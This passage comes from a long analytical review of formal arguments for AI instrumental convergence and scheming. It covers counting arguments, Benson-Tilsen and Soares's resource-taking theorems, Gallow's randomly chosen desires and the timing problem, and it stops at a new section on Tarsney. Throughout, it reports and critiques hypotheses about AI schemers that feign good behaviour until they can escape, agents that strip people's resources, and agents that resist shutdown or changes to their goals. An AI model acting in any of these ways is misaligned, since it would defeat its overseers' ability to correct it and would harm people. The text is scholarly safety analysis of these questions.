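Belrose and Pope also consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's restricted version of the principle of indifference, which applies only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining the outcome. A defender might then count goals instead of behaviours, arguing that goals explain behaviour. Belrose and Pope answer that a network learns many habits suited to particular contexts, and that a "goal" is just a convenient description of the resulting pattern. Carlsmith replies that goals can explain behaviour in a stronger sense. For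 example, someone may buy a ticket to New York because they want to go there and have worked out that a ticket will help.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. This goes well beyond their main argument, because refuting a reason to expect scheming does not show that scheming is very unlikely. They do give some direct evidence, but discuss it only briefly. For example, they argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it sees a chance to escape.

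Carlsmith also defended the hazy argument in a comment, using an analogy. Suppose Bob played golf last week, even though his town has far more cinemas than golf courses. This tells us little about which restaurant he chose. Likewise, the fact that networks don't overfit counts against scheming only if whatever prevents overfitting also works against schemers. Carlsmith thought it worth investigating whether it does, and wrote that good evidence about what training favours would make the counting argument much less important.

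### Turner's essay

Turner's March 2024 essay drew on a draft by Belrose and Pope and repeated their overfitting example. He concluded that counting arguments provide almost no evidence that ordinary language-model training, followed by light training on human feedback, will produce schemers. In a footnote, he called himself something of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments because he had written two papers of them, the 2021 and 2022 power-seeking papers.

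Turner said he was not arguing that alignment is easy, and he excluded systems that people deliberately train to act as autonomous agents from the essay's conclusion. He still worried that people would build such agents and give them large projects. This is a big exception, since developers have strong commercial reasons to build systems that can pursue goals over long periods.

Turner thought the usual arguments were wrong to count functions, meaning ways of turning inputs into outputs. He thought it would make more sense to count the settings of a network's parameters that produce each function. Some functions are produced by many more settings than others, so training may be much more likely to find them. But he thought nobody understood networks well enough to do this count for scheming.

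### Counting programs instead of functions

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that he had never meant to count functions. He illustrated the difference between counting functions and counting programs with a set of points on a straight line. Infinitely many functions fit the points but depart from the line elsewhere, and only one continues the line, but many different programs compute that one function.

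Suppose all programs are 30 bits long, and a program for the line needs only 10 of them. The other 20 bits can be anything, which gives about a million versions. If storing the points one by one takes 25 bits, only 5 are left to determine what happens elsewhere, so only 32 programs memorise the points. Counting programs therefore predicts that a learner will find the line, which is roughly what happens with real networks.

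A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that a specification that leaves the goal blank is shorter than one that sets it to "helpfulness", and that if random leftover bits fill the blank, the result will almost certainly be a bad goal. On this view, counting and simplicity are two ways of making the same argument. But this assumes that a network has something like a blank for its goal, and that training tends to find short programs. If training instead favours programs that run quickly, honest programs have an advantage, because a deceptive one has to keep track of both the truth and its false story.

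Another commenter asked what counting goals adds to the argument once we weight them by simplicity. We can infer that a given lottery ticket will probably lose because most tickets lose and every ticket has the same chance of winning. But if a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its chance of heads is close to 0.6, even though most possible values are not.

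The same commenter pointed to a follow-up result from CoinRun. When the researchers moved the coin in only a couple of per cent of training levels, the agent learned to go to the coin. Astronomically many strange goals also fit those levels, but the agent learned none of them. This is good evidence against treating all the goals that fit the training as equally likely. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because the CoinRun agent was far too simple to scheme, and a capable schemer would also have gone to the coin.

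### Which objections carry over

The objections apply differently to the two counting arguments, so an answer to one argument may leave the other standing.

| Objection | Against the argument for scheming | Against the argument for power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Goals are not equally likely | Applies | Applies |
| Networks generalise, although most functions that fit their training data do not | Applies to counts of functions, but not clearly to counts of programs | The same, if the count covers goals that fit the training |
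| Designers choose rewards with care | Weak, because a schemer gets high reward whatever they choose | Strong against counts of all possible rearrangements |
| Pretending takes extra reasoning | Applies | Does not apply to an agent that avoids shutdown without having pretended |
| The goal may drift during training | Applies, because a schemer behaves well partly to protect its goal | Does not apply, because the final goal may still favour power |

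Krakovna and Kramár's theorem is closest to the overfitting example, because it counts goals that agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. Anyone who bases a forecast on the 2021 theorems has to explain both how training narrows the possible goals and how it selects among those that remain.

### The debate in 2026

The dispute has since turned to whether a count can give even a starting estimate. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, uses Bertrand's paradox to argue that the estimate depends on how we describe the possibilities. Suppose a triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle, and we draw a random straight line from one point on the circle to another. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius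 and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random from inside the circle. A "random" line has no definite meaning until someone says how it is chosen, and the post argues that the same is true of a random goal.

A commenter answered that friendly goals would be rare under almost any description that didn't have very specific information built into it. The post's author replied that this was itself a counting argument, about descriptions instead of goals. The author also compared goals to DNA. Hardly any of the possible DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced many such animals with legs. *Counting Arguments and AI*, by Gyges, makes a similar comparison with the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare among possible ones for evolution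 to have found them by chance.

These comparisons show that selection can find rare things, but evolution selected for legs and proteins that worked. Whether training selects as reliably for goals that people would want is disputed. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* accepts that counts give some evidence, but argues that they should carry less weight the further they are from how developers actually train systems.

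The commenter's illustrative figures support giving counting arguments little weight. The figures start with an astronomically small chance that a randomly chosen superintelligent network would be friendly. In this example, training on large amounts of data raises the chance to about 20 per cent, and further training raises it to perhaps 50 per cent. The commenter acknowledged that almost all the work is in determining how the details of training change the starting estimate.

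## Resource-taking in the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares

The objections to counting goals don't apply to the oldest of the four formal papers, because Benson-Tilsen and Soares analyze a single agent with a fixed utility function. They work out when that agent will take resources from a part of the universe it cares about little or not at all.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares were answering people who thought a superintelligent system would have no reason to interfere with us. The physicist Frank Tipler had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Others expected such agents to behave well because they would benefit from cooperation and trade.

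In the model, the universe consists of separate regions, such as the Earth and the asteroid belt. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. Some actions require particular resources, and an action can use up resources, return them or produce more. Machines and know-how count as resources too. A rocket, for example, lets the agent act in regions where it could do nothing before. One region can affect another only through the resources the agent moves between them.

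The agent gives the final state of each region a score, and its utility is the sum of these scores. It is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score. The model is deterministic, and the agent always finds the plan with the highest utility.

### The three theorems

The theorems concern what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a plan for one region that returns every resource it borrows and also produces new ones. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later generate enough to replace it. Strictly, their definition requires every step to return what it borrowed, so the panels don't qualify. A looser definition would probably work, as long as the agent could do without the energy in the meantime.

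1. If the agent is indifferent to a region and has a cheap lunch there that doesn't interfere with its best plan, then at least one best plan takes resources from the region. Another plan that leaves the region alone may be equally good.
2. If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it ever could without them, then every best plan takes some.
3. The same is true of a region the agent does care about, if the gain elsewhere is large enough.

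The condition for a large enough gain is

U(with) > U(without) + Δ.

Here U(without) is the most the agent can achieve in all the other regions using nothing from this one, and U(with) is what it can achieve in those other regions with the resources it takes from this one. Δ is the difference between the scores of this region's best and worst states.

Suppose a region scores 10 at best and 0 at worst, so Δ is 10. The agent can score 50 elsewhere without the region's resources and 65 with them. Even if taking the resources ruins the region, the total is 65. If the agent takes nothing, the total is at most 50 + 10 = 60, so it will take something.

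The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the resources raised the score elsewhere only to 55, the theorem would not imply that the agent takes them. But the agent would still take them if doing so lowered the region's score only from 10 to 8, because its total score would be 63 rather than 60.

The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because the theorems guarantee only one action that produces new resources, and putting a solar panel on an empty roof could be enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe it more strongly, writing that an agent will "strip" a region it has no preferences about whenever this yields net resources.

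### A small Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy model called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell contains a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also use a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or vice versa. Each region has a weight, and the agent tries to maximize the weighted number of 1s at the end.

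Suppose there are two regions with two cells each, and the agent starts with no energy. People live in one region, which has a weight of 1 and whose cells are both 1. The cells in the other region are both 0. The table gives the totals for two possible weights on the other region.

| Plan | People's region | Other region | Total if the other weight is 1.5 | Total if the other weight is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
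| Do nothing | 11 | 00 | 2 | 2 |
| Burn one cell in the other region to improve its neighbour | 11 | X1 | **3.5** | **5** |
| Burn one of people's cells to improve one cell elsewhere | X1 | 10 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Burn both of people's cells to improve both cells elsewhere | XX | 11 | 3 | **6** |

With a weight of 3 on the other region, the agent destroys people's region. With a weight of 1.5, it still cares more about the other region but leaves people's region alone, because it can get some energy without touching people's cells. The switch comes at a weight of 2, which follows from the inequality. If the weight on the other region is W, the agent can reach W there on its own and 2W with people's energy. Since Δ is 2, the condition is 2W > W + 2, or W > 2.

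If the weight on people's region were 0, the agent would burn both of their cells for any positive W. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a general version of this. If the other regions contain at least as many 0s as people's region has cells, every best plan burns all of people's cells or all but one. This result is much closer to stripping than anything in the three theorems, but it depends on the toy model's assumptions that burning requires no resources and nobody resists.

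The agent can also favour people. Suppose people's region has a weight of 3 and contains 00, while the other has a weight of 1 and contains 11. The agent burns both cells in the other region and turns people's region into 11, for a total of 6.

### What taking would cost

Turner, who later led the work on the 2021 theorems, summarised the paper in *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’* and at first described the instrumental convergence hypothesis as proven. A commenter objected that a result in a toy model cannot prove a hypothesis about the world, and asked how sensitive the result was to changes in the model and how relevant it was to reality. The commenter still expected convergence to appear in many other toy models. Turner agreed and edited the sentence to claim a proof only in "a reasonable toy model".

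The result depends on whether the resources are worth more to the agent than what it uses up extracting them. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares was executive director, includes this condition. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think the resources would meet it. They cite estimates that each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and has about 100 million joules stored in living matter. They add that the far greater amount of energy in space isn't enough reason to expect the agent to leave the Earth's energy alone, since it could take both.

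This reply is right within the model, where the agent acts in every region at every step and work on Earth never delays work in the asteroid belt. A real system with a limited number of machines might have to choose where to send them first, and it could do better by ignoring a region that yields less. It might not ignore the Earth for long, though, because the machines would presumably multiply.

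People's resistance also reduces what the agent gains by taking resources. The model has no other agents, so it represents people only through how their region responds to the agent's actions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares predict that the agent will trade with people as long as trade brings in more than force, and they accept that this is likely unless the machine is much more powerful than humanity as a whole. They also predict that an agent with such an advantage would "readily" use it, but the model doesn't show whether any machine will become that powerful.

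### Agents that are indifferent to people

Thorstad (2024) finds the two theorems about indifferent agents plausible but not very informative. He compares such an agent's attitude to humanity with his own attitude to coffee beans, which he grinds every morning with little concern for their welfare, and says nobody should be surprised that such an agent would treat us badly. The argument for catastrophe, however, is supposed to cover a wide variety of agents, including those that care about people.

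Benson-Tilsen and Soares would hardly dispute the first part, since they write that readers who find Omohundro's arguments obvious will find the theorems trivial, and that the model "is not intended to be surprising". But the theorems are a reply to Tipler, who expected powerful agents to leave us alone. They also hold whatever the agent wants in the other regions. An indifferent agent has a use for people's energy whether it wants paperclips or proofs, so this is a real convergence result, though only for indifferent agents.

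Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that "most agents" will have a strong incentive to gather resources, but they give no count or probability to support "most", and their theorems don't estimate how many agents would be indifferent or nearly so. Applying their result to future AI systems requires showing that training is likely to produce agents that care little about people. This brings back the dispute about counting goals, which the model had seemed to avoid.

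### Trading one region against another

The theorem about regions the agent cares about does cover a wider range of agents. Thorstad thinks it describes a familiar trade-off, since most decision-makers sometimes should move resources from one place to another. A government can tax a rich region to build hospitals in a poor one without disempowering anybody. He distinguishes two claims. The first is that a superintelligent agent is likely to meet some trade-off that it thinks worth making at people's expense. The second is that it is likely to meet one that would permanently disempower humanity, and only this claim would support the argument for catastrophe. Thorstad considers even the second claim a case of premise shifting, because it is about trade-offs between regions, whereas Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about the goals agents will pursue.

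The theorem doesn't show that agents are likely to face catastrophic trade-offs, because it guarantees only that at least one action produces resources. The Bit Universe contains such trade-offs, as when the agent burns both of the people's cells. Whether real agents would face similar choices depends on what they could gain elsewhere and how much they cared about people, and the theorem specifies neither.

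Thorstad adds that philosophers have long studied how to resist bad trade-offs, for example between generations or species. He mentions limits on how much utility an agent can get, aversion to risk, and moral constraints on what it may do. In this model, utility already has an upper limit because every region has finitely many states, yet the agent still burns people's cells when the other weight is 3. The limit would have to be low enough that the other regions could never outweigh people's. Risk aversion would change nothing because the agent faces no risk, though it might matter in a world with chance. A constraint against burning people's cells would work, and the agent would get a total of 5.

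Thorstad also suggests multiplying the utility of an act by the probability that people would judge it not to be catastrophic. If people were certain to accept the plan worth 5, the agent would choose the plan worth 6 only if they were at least five-sixths likely to accept that too. But this method fails if utilities can be negative. A plan worth −6 with a one in ten chance of approval would count as −0.6, so disapproval would make it more attractive. Thorstad's other suggestion, to have the agent ignore any act with too low a probability of approval, avoids this problem. Both require an agent that predicts people's judgments accurately and a way to make it act on those predictions. Thorstad grants that much more could be said about them.

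### Setting the weight on people's region

Thorstad's most direct objection applies his charge of designer neutrality to the weights in the Bit Universe. These weights come from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares give no reason to expect a low weight on people's region. Designers would naturally want a high one, and Thorstad says it would be "a simple matter" for them to provide it. Resources would then flow toward people, as in the example where their region has a weight of 3.

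The objection works if people want as many 1s as possible in their region. But the weight only sets how much each of those 1s adds to the agent's total, so a higher weight can make people worse off if they want something else. Suppose a 1 is farmland and a 0 is forest, and people want to keep one of each. Their region reads 10 and the other region reads 11. If people's region has a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of 3, the agent gains nothing by changing either. If we swap the weights, the agent burns a cell in the other region and uses the energy to turn people's forest into farmland. This raises its total from 5 to 7 but removes the forest people wanted to keep.

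Benson-Tilsen and Soares make this point themselves, writing that for larger weights the agent sets many of the bits in people's region to 1 and burns the rest, and that people are unlikely to be satisfied with the result. Thorstad quotes the passage but mainly answers the part about weights. To protect people, designers would have to get both the weight and the scoring of people's region right, and he doesn't argue that this would be simple.

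He does say, correctly, that the rest of the passage goes beyond the paper's results. Benson-Tilsen and Soares claim that human preferences are "complicated and independent of the preferences of" the agent. They do not prove this, but cite two earlier works, one of which is *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis Bostrom defends there allows for independence but does not make it likely. Bostrom even lists the designers' competence as one way to predict what a superintelligent agent will want, because if they can build in the goal they choose, the agent will pursue it.

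Without the assumption of independence, the Bit Universe doesn't show that people would be dissatisfied. If people wanted one particular pattern of 0s and 1s in a region of 20 cells, and every pattern was equally likely to be the one they wanted, an agent that filled the region with 1s would have about a one in a million chance of satisfying them. But designers who know roughly what people want don't choose the agent's pattern at random, so this figure is open to the same objection as other counts of possible goals.

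Benson-Tilsen and Soares name two ways designers can avoid the danger. They can refrain from building powerful agents that maximise a utility function, or they can choose a function that gives the agent the right incentives toward people's region. MIRI calls putting human values into the utility function the "most obvious" way to avoid harmful goals. Thorstad's proposal to have designers favour people is therefore a simple version of a remedy the paper already recommends. The two sides disagree about how hard that remedy would be to implement, and the theorems have no bearing on that.

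Thorstad leaves this model out of his 2026 paper, where he notes that it is the exception among theorems that mostly build on the work of Turner and colleagues. In a footnote, he says he argues against it in a longer version, available on request. But the 2026 paper contains a concession that bears on the weights. Thorstad says it is easy to see how rewards could go badly wrong if designers had to write them as formulas and build them into the agent, which is how the agent in the Bit Universe gets its goal. He still objects that a system able to overpower humanity would understand people too well to need such a goal.

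## Gallow's test with randomly chosen desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow picks an agent's desires at random, whereas Benson-Tilsen and Soares gave their agent a goal and worked out what it would do. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, about whose desires we know nothing, and calculates how likely those desires are to make one choice better than another. If resources and survival help with most goals, Sia should tend to choose them whatever it wants.

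Gallow reads orthogonality to mean that creating a superintelligence without designing its desires amounts to picking them at random from all possible desires. He thinks it fair to object that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary, or that it might not want anything at all. He sets these objections aside to see how much would follow if Bostrom were right.

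### How Sia gets its desires

Gallow starts with a finite list of "worlds", each a way that history as a whole could turn out. Sia's desires give each world W a number, D(W), which is higher the better that world satisfies them. We don't know these numbers, so Gallow treats them as random, under three conditions:

- **Equal expectation.** Our best estimate of the number is the same for every world. Gallow calls this value μ.
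- **Symmetry.** Each number is as likely to be above μ by a given amount as below it by that amount.
- **Independence.** Learning how much Sia likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

Drawing a separate number for each world from the same bell curve meets all three conditions. Gallow calls this sampling desires "normally", and one of his results requires it.

Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. For an act A, this is

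EU(A) = the sum over all worlds of P(W if Sia does A) × D(W).

When there are n acts to choose from, Gallow counts an act as convergent if Sia has a better than 1 in n chance of choosing it. This is a low threshold, since with ten acts an 11 per cent chance would be enough. Gallow specifies the decision and randomises only the desires, because he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions a superintelligent agent might face.

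### Small and grand worlds

Some of the results depend on how much detail the worlds contain. Suppose a drinks machine has buttons for tea, coffee and cocoa, and a fourth that picks one of the three at random. If a world specifies only which drink Sia gets, different acts can lead to the same world, and Gallow calls this a small-world decision. The random button then can't be better than all the others, because its expected utility is an average of the values of the three drinks.

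In a grand-world decision, each world includes the act Sia chose. Getting tea from the tea button and getting it from the random button are now different worlds, so an agent that likes surprises could prefer the random button to all the others.

Gallow mostly uses grand worlds, since real agents can care about what they do as well as what results. If Sia wants to calculate the digits of pi, for example, we shouldn't assume that it would be willing to stop calculating to repurpose humanity's atoms. He notes that much of the earlier formal work, including work by Turner and colleagues and by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, starts from small worlds.

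### The five propositions

Gallow first considers one-off decisions, in which Sia chooses once.

| Proposition | What it claims | Assumption about desires | Grand worlds only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each over the other | None | No |
| 2 | For any act, infinitely many desires make it better than every alternative | None | Yes |
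| 3 | Sia is as likely to prefer A to B as B to A | The three conditions | No |
| 4 | The less an act leaves to chance, the more likely Sia is to choose it | Normal sampling | Yes |
| 5 | With n acts available, Sia has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given one | The three conditions | Yes |

The first two propositions are preliminary, because they concern only what is possible, and convergence is a claim about what is likely. The proof of Proposition 2 assigns a high number to every world in which Sia does A and a low number to every other world, so an agent with these desires just wants to do A.

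Proposition 3 follows from symmetry and independence. Every set of desires has a mirror image, in which a world valued at 5 above μ is valued at 5 below it. The mirror image is as likely as the original, and it reverses Sia's preference between any two acts. So between building a factory and counting sheep, Sia is equally likely to prefer either.

No act in a one-off decision can have more than a 50 per cent chance of being the best one available, because it has to beat every alternative and has only an even chance of beating any particular one.

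#### Why Sia favours predictable acts

With three or more acts, some can still be more likely to win than others. The average of many dice is usually closer to 3.5 than a single roll is. In the same way, the expected utility of an act with many possible outcomes is usually close to μ, because it averages many random numbers. With normal sampling, its spread around μ is

σ × √(the sum over all worlds of P(W if Sia does A)²),

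where σ is the spread for a single world. The spread is σ for an act with a certain outcome, 0.71σ for an act with two equally likely outcomes, and 0.5σ for one with four.

An act whose expected utility has a wide spread is more likely to be the best of several, and also more likely to be the worst. Suppose A and B each have one certain outcome, while C has so many possible outcomes that its expected utility is always almost exactly μ. C is then best only if A and B both fall below μ, which happens a quarter of the time. A and B are each best three-eighths of the time. Gallow gives a milder example with three acts whose spreads differ less, and Sia chooses them about 38, 33 and 29 per cent of the time.

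C's one-quarter share is also the minimum for three acts under Proposition 5. Any act has an even chance of beating each alternative, and an act that has beaten one is more likely to beat the next. The chance of beating all n − 1 alternatives is therefore at least (½)ⁿ⁻¹, which is 12.5 per cent for four acts and about 0.2 per cent for ten.

Gallow sees no general link between leaving less to chance and the means on Bostrom's list. Cognitive enhancement may leave more to chance, because Sia can't foresee what it will choose once it is cleverer. Survival may also leave more to chance if Sia is a new and disruptive presence in the world. Even where the bias applies, it may be small. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but even 500,000,000 is a very unlikely answer.

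### Decisions with several steps

Instrumental goals usually matter because of what an agent can do later, so Gallow also considers sequences of choices. Decision theorists disagree about how a rational agent should make these choices. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do at each later step and chooses its next step accordingly.

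A sophisticated Sia can end up much worse off than a resolute one. In one of Gallow's examples, an infallible predictor has already given Sia 100 paperclips if it foresaw that Sia would hand over one paperclip later. Sia can first give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. Gallow assumes that Sia picks whichever act it would be gladdest to learn it had chosen. Such an agent will hand over the paperclip only if it doesn't know the prediction. A sophisticated Sia foresees this, gives up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant and ends up with 9. A resolute Sia keeps the 90, hands over one paperclip as planned and ends up with 99.

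#### Take or Wait

In Take or Wait, Sia sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Suppose there are five prizes, and each is equally likely to be Sia's favourite. Sia takes the first prize only if that is the favourite, so it waits on the first day with probability 4/5.

Both kinds of agent are more likely to wait, but for different reasons. A resolute Sia chooses among five plans, four of which begin with waiting. A sophisticated Sia compares the first prize with the best of the other four. Gallow concludes that Sia has a bias toward choices that allow more choices later. The reasoning is the same as in the hallway example.

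The 4/5 probability doesn't follow from Gallow's three conditions alone, because they allow some worlds' values to vary more than others'. If the first prize's value varied far more than the rest, Sia would take that prize about half the time.

#### Keeping or changing desires

Gallow next lets Sia choose whether to change its desires. If Sia keeps them, it can later choose between a and b. If it changes them, the new desires will make it choose a. When Sia cares only about whether it gets a or b, keeping its desires is never worse and is better whenever it prefers b.

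In the grand-world version, Sia might also care about whether its desires change. Three worlds can result: Sia keeps its desires and gets a, keeps them and gets b, or changes them and gets a. If the values Sia assigns to these worlds are independent and follow the same distribution, each world is equally likely to be the best, so Sia keeps its desires two-thirds of the time.

This result depends on the options that come with each choice. Suppose people will switch Sia off unless it accepts the new desires. Keeping its desires then leads to one world and changing them to another, so Sia is equally likely to prefer either.

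Gallow also describes a case in which Sia wants to press the left button as often as possible, but pressing either button makes it want to press the other. Sia could keep its present goal only by never pressing the left button, which would defeat that goal. Gallow thinks that in a great many decisions Sia is more likely to keep its desires than to change them, but he doesn't estimate how often Sia would face such decisions.

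#### Russian roulette

An option that leaves Sia more choices later can also make it more likely to die. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If Sia survives, it gets the same choice again. With a maximum of five rounds, there are six plans, from playing no rounds to playing all five. If a resolute Sia is equally likely to choose each plan, it has a five in six chance of starting with roulette and about a one in three chance of dying.

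The example separates the two ideas, but only because taking the safe option leaves Sia with no further choices. In most real situations an agent that stays alive has more choices than one that dies, so a bias toward having choices would usually favour survival.

Gallow finds biases toward leaving less to chance, keeping one's desires and having more choices later. Only the second is on Bostrom's list. He finds no general bias toward survival, cognitive enhancement, resource acquisition or better technology.

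### Plans and first steps

In 2023 Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* on LessWrong. One commenter objected that none of the decisions in it involved anything like gathering resources or improving technology, which agents do to be better placed later. Gallow answered that he wanted to prove results about every decision rather than a particular one. By Proposition 3, a resolute Sia is as likely to prefer one plan to another as the reverse, whatever the plans involve.

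The commenter replied that this was the wrong comparison. Any two particular plans may be equally likely to win even if nearly all the best plans start by improving technology. In Take or Wait, for example, Sia is as likely to prefer the first prize to the second as the reverse, but it starts by waiting four times out of five. Convergence depends on how likely Sia is to take a particular first step, and Proposition 3 doesn't settle that.

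Suppose Sia can gather resources and then paint a fence either red or blue, or skip the resources and let a coin toss decide the colour. If Sia cares only about the colour, gathering resources is always better. In a grand-world decision, a red fence that Sia chose and a red fence that the coin toss produced belong to different worlds with unrelated values. If those values are drawn from a normal distribution, Sia still gathers resources about 70 per cent of the time. Gallow's assumptions can therefore produce a bias toward gathering resources, at least when doing so requires no sacrifice and gives Sia more control.

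### Unrelated worlds

Several commenters objected to the independence condition. Nearly any agent we can imagine would value two worlds that differ by a single paperclip almost equally, but under Gallow's conditions their values are as unrelated as those of any other two worlds. One commenter said that real goals "very strongly" violate the condition and suggested drawing the random values from a Gaussian process instead, so that similar worlds get similar values.

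Proposition 3 would still hold after this change if every world had the same expected value, because flipping all the desires at once would still give an equally likely set. But Proposition 4 would be much weaker. Suppose an act has 100 equally likely outcomes that differ only in where a speck of dust lands. If the outcomes' values are independent, the act's expected utility has a tenth of the spread of that of an act with only one possible outcome, so Sia is less likely to choose it. If the values have a correlation of 0.9 (1 would mean they always matched), the spread is about 95 per cent of that of the single-outcome act, and the bias almost disappears.

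Assuming independence also obscures one of the main advantages of technology. The commenter who had objected to the comparison of plans imagined a world without chance, where better technology makes each action ten times as powerful but doesn't change the number of available actions. Neither of Gallow's biases about chance and later choices would apply in that world.

For example, suppose Sia can push a crate a centimetre to the left or right, or fetch a forklift and move it ten metres to the left or right. If the values of all four results are independent and have the same distribution, Sia fetches the forklift half the time. But if Sia hardly cares about the difference between the two nearby positions, it is in effect choosing among three results, two of which require the forklift, so the chance of fetching it rises to about two-thirds.

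A commenter doubted that Gallow's models matched reality. Gallow replied that his view of rationality was standard expected-utility theory, so any objection should be to his distribution of desires. He had chosen the most natural one he could think of, to be charitable to the convergence thesis, and he asked which distribution its defenders would use instead. This is a fair challenge to anyone who says that "most" goals favour power. Another commenter thought that every distribution was arbitrary except the one that actual training produces.

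### Acts as ends in themselves

Grand worlds let Sia value any act for its own sake. Ngo and Turner had already discussed a similar difficulty with utility functions over whole histories. If an agent can give any value to any whole history, whatever it does is optimal under some utility function. A robot that walks in circles, for example, may put the highest value on histories in which it does so. Ofer's proposal to add a complete record of past actions to every state raises the same problem for Turner's theorems.

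Gallow is right that orthogonality allows desires about acts, and an argument that covers all possible goals can't leave them out. But grand worlds, together with independence, also make the value of a red fence depend as much on how it became red as on whether it is red. An agent with such desires has little use for the idea of a better means to the same result, because a different means always produces a different world. In the fence example, if the values of same-coloured fences have a correlation of 0.9, Sia gathers resources about 87 per cent of the time instead of 70 per cent.

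*The Veto Variable* answers Gallow without relying on any bias across random desires. If a goal takes time to achieve, being switched off too early makes success less likely, so the goal itself gives the agent a reason to keep running. This holds for such goals but leaves open how many agents would have them. Gallow told a commenter that Sia's desires also cover worlds in which it dies early or never exists, and that it could want either.

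Gallow also distinguished between wanting one's desires not to change and wanting to keep having them. An agent that dies stops having its desires without their being changed, so the bias he found toward desire preservation doesn't by itself give Sia a reason to resist shutdown.

### The timing problem

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) illustrates Bostrom's case for goal-content integrity with an agent that makes paperclips. The agent would judge any new goal by how many paperclips it would lead to, so it would normally keep the goal it has.

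Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing those ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis assumes only that agents are means-rational. Southan and colleagues argue that abandoning a goal doesn't violate means-rationality, because by the time the agent fails to take the required means to that goal, it no longer has the goal.

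In an example from Southan and colleagues, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She gives up this goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. They see no moment at which she was instrumentally irrational, because nobody had offered her cake on Monday and she no longer had the goal on Tuesday. They don't predict that agents will drop their goals. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, Southan agreed that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

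#### The delay objection

A critic in the same discussion replied that the mistake happens earlier, using a slightly simplified version of another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. The critic argued that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows she must keep the goal to finish painting it.

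Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will later lack the means to your goal, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. They argue that Marian will not have failed at any goal she holds at the time of the failure. The critic replies that means-irrationality is failing to take the necessary means, whether or not you achieve the goal.

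The critic seems right about goals that concern the state of the world. If Marian wants the wall to be blue by Tuesday night, throwing away her only brush on Monday is a mistake on Monday, and giving up her goal has the same effect on the wall. The exception is more plausible for goals that matter only while someone has them. For example, a person who means to eat whenever they are hungry makes no mistake by taking a pill that prevents hunger.

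#### Which goal judges the future

Other commenters put the objection in terms of utility functions. Suppose an agent makes 10 paperclips a day for ten days. If it switches to making cakes after the first day, it will end up with 10 paperclips instead of 100. An agent that scores the whole future by its present goal will therefore refuse to switch. If it scored each day by whatever goal it had on that day, it would want to adopt a goal that was trivial to achieve. One commenter thought the paper's argument applied only to extremely short-sighted agents.

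Southan rejected both descriptions, arguing that an agent can use its present goal to think about the future and still regard failure as irrelevant in a future where it no longer has that goal. A commenter replied that people had tried and failed to find a satisfactory formal description of agents that are indifferent to changes in their goals.

The dispute then turned to what it means to have a goal. Gandhi would presumably refuse a pill that made him want to commit murder, because he cares whether people die and not just about acting on his present wishes. One critic thought any agent worth worrying about would have goals of this kind. Another argued that something an agent doesn't care about achieving is hardly a goal. Southan preferred to define a final goal more broadly, as anything an agent pursues for its own sake, because a superintelligent agent might not care about things the way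 people do.

Gallow's Sia is much more like Gandhi. It ranks complete histories by its present desires, so it has a reason to avoid any change of desires that would lead to a history it now likes less. The two-thirds figure therefore assumes a kind of preference that Southan and colleagues say instrumental rationality doesn't require. Southan agreed that AI systems might plausibly have such preferences, and that this would be a reason to expect them to protect their goals. But that reason would depend on how people are likely to build the systems, whereas Bostrom and Omohundro wanted a conclusion that would hold even for a completely alien mind.

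## Tarsney's partial defence of convergent power-seeking

Tarsney looks for a conclusion about power that holds even when nobody knows an agent's goals. He reads Gallow and Thorstad as finding that convergent power-seeking lacks support, not that it is false. His 2025 paper offers a general argument for convergent power-seeking and then proves a limit on what anyone can predict from it.

### Decision trees and the random agent

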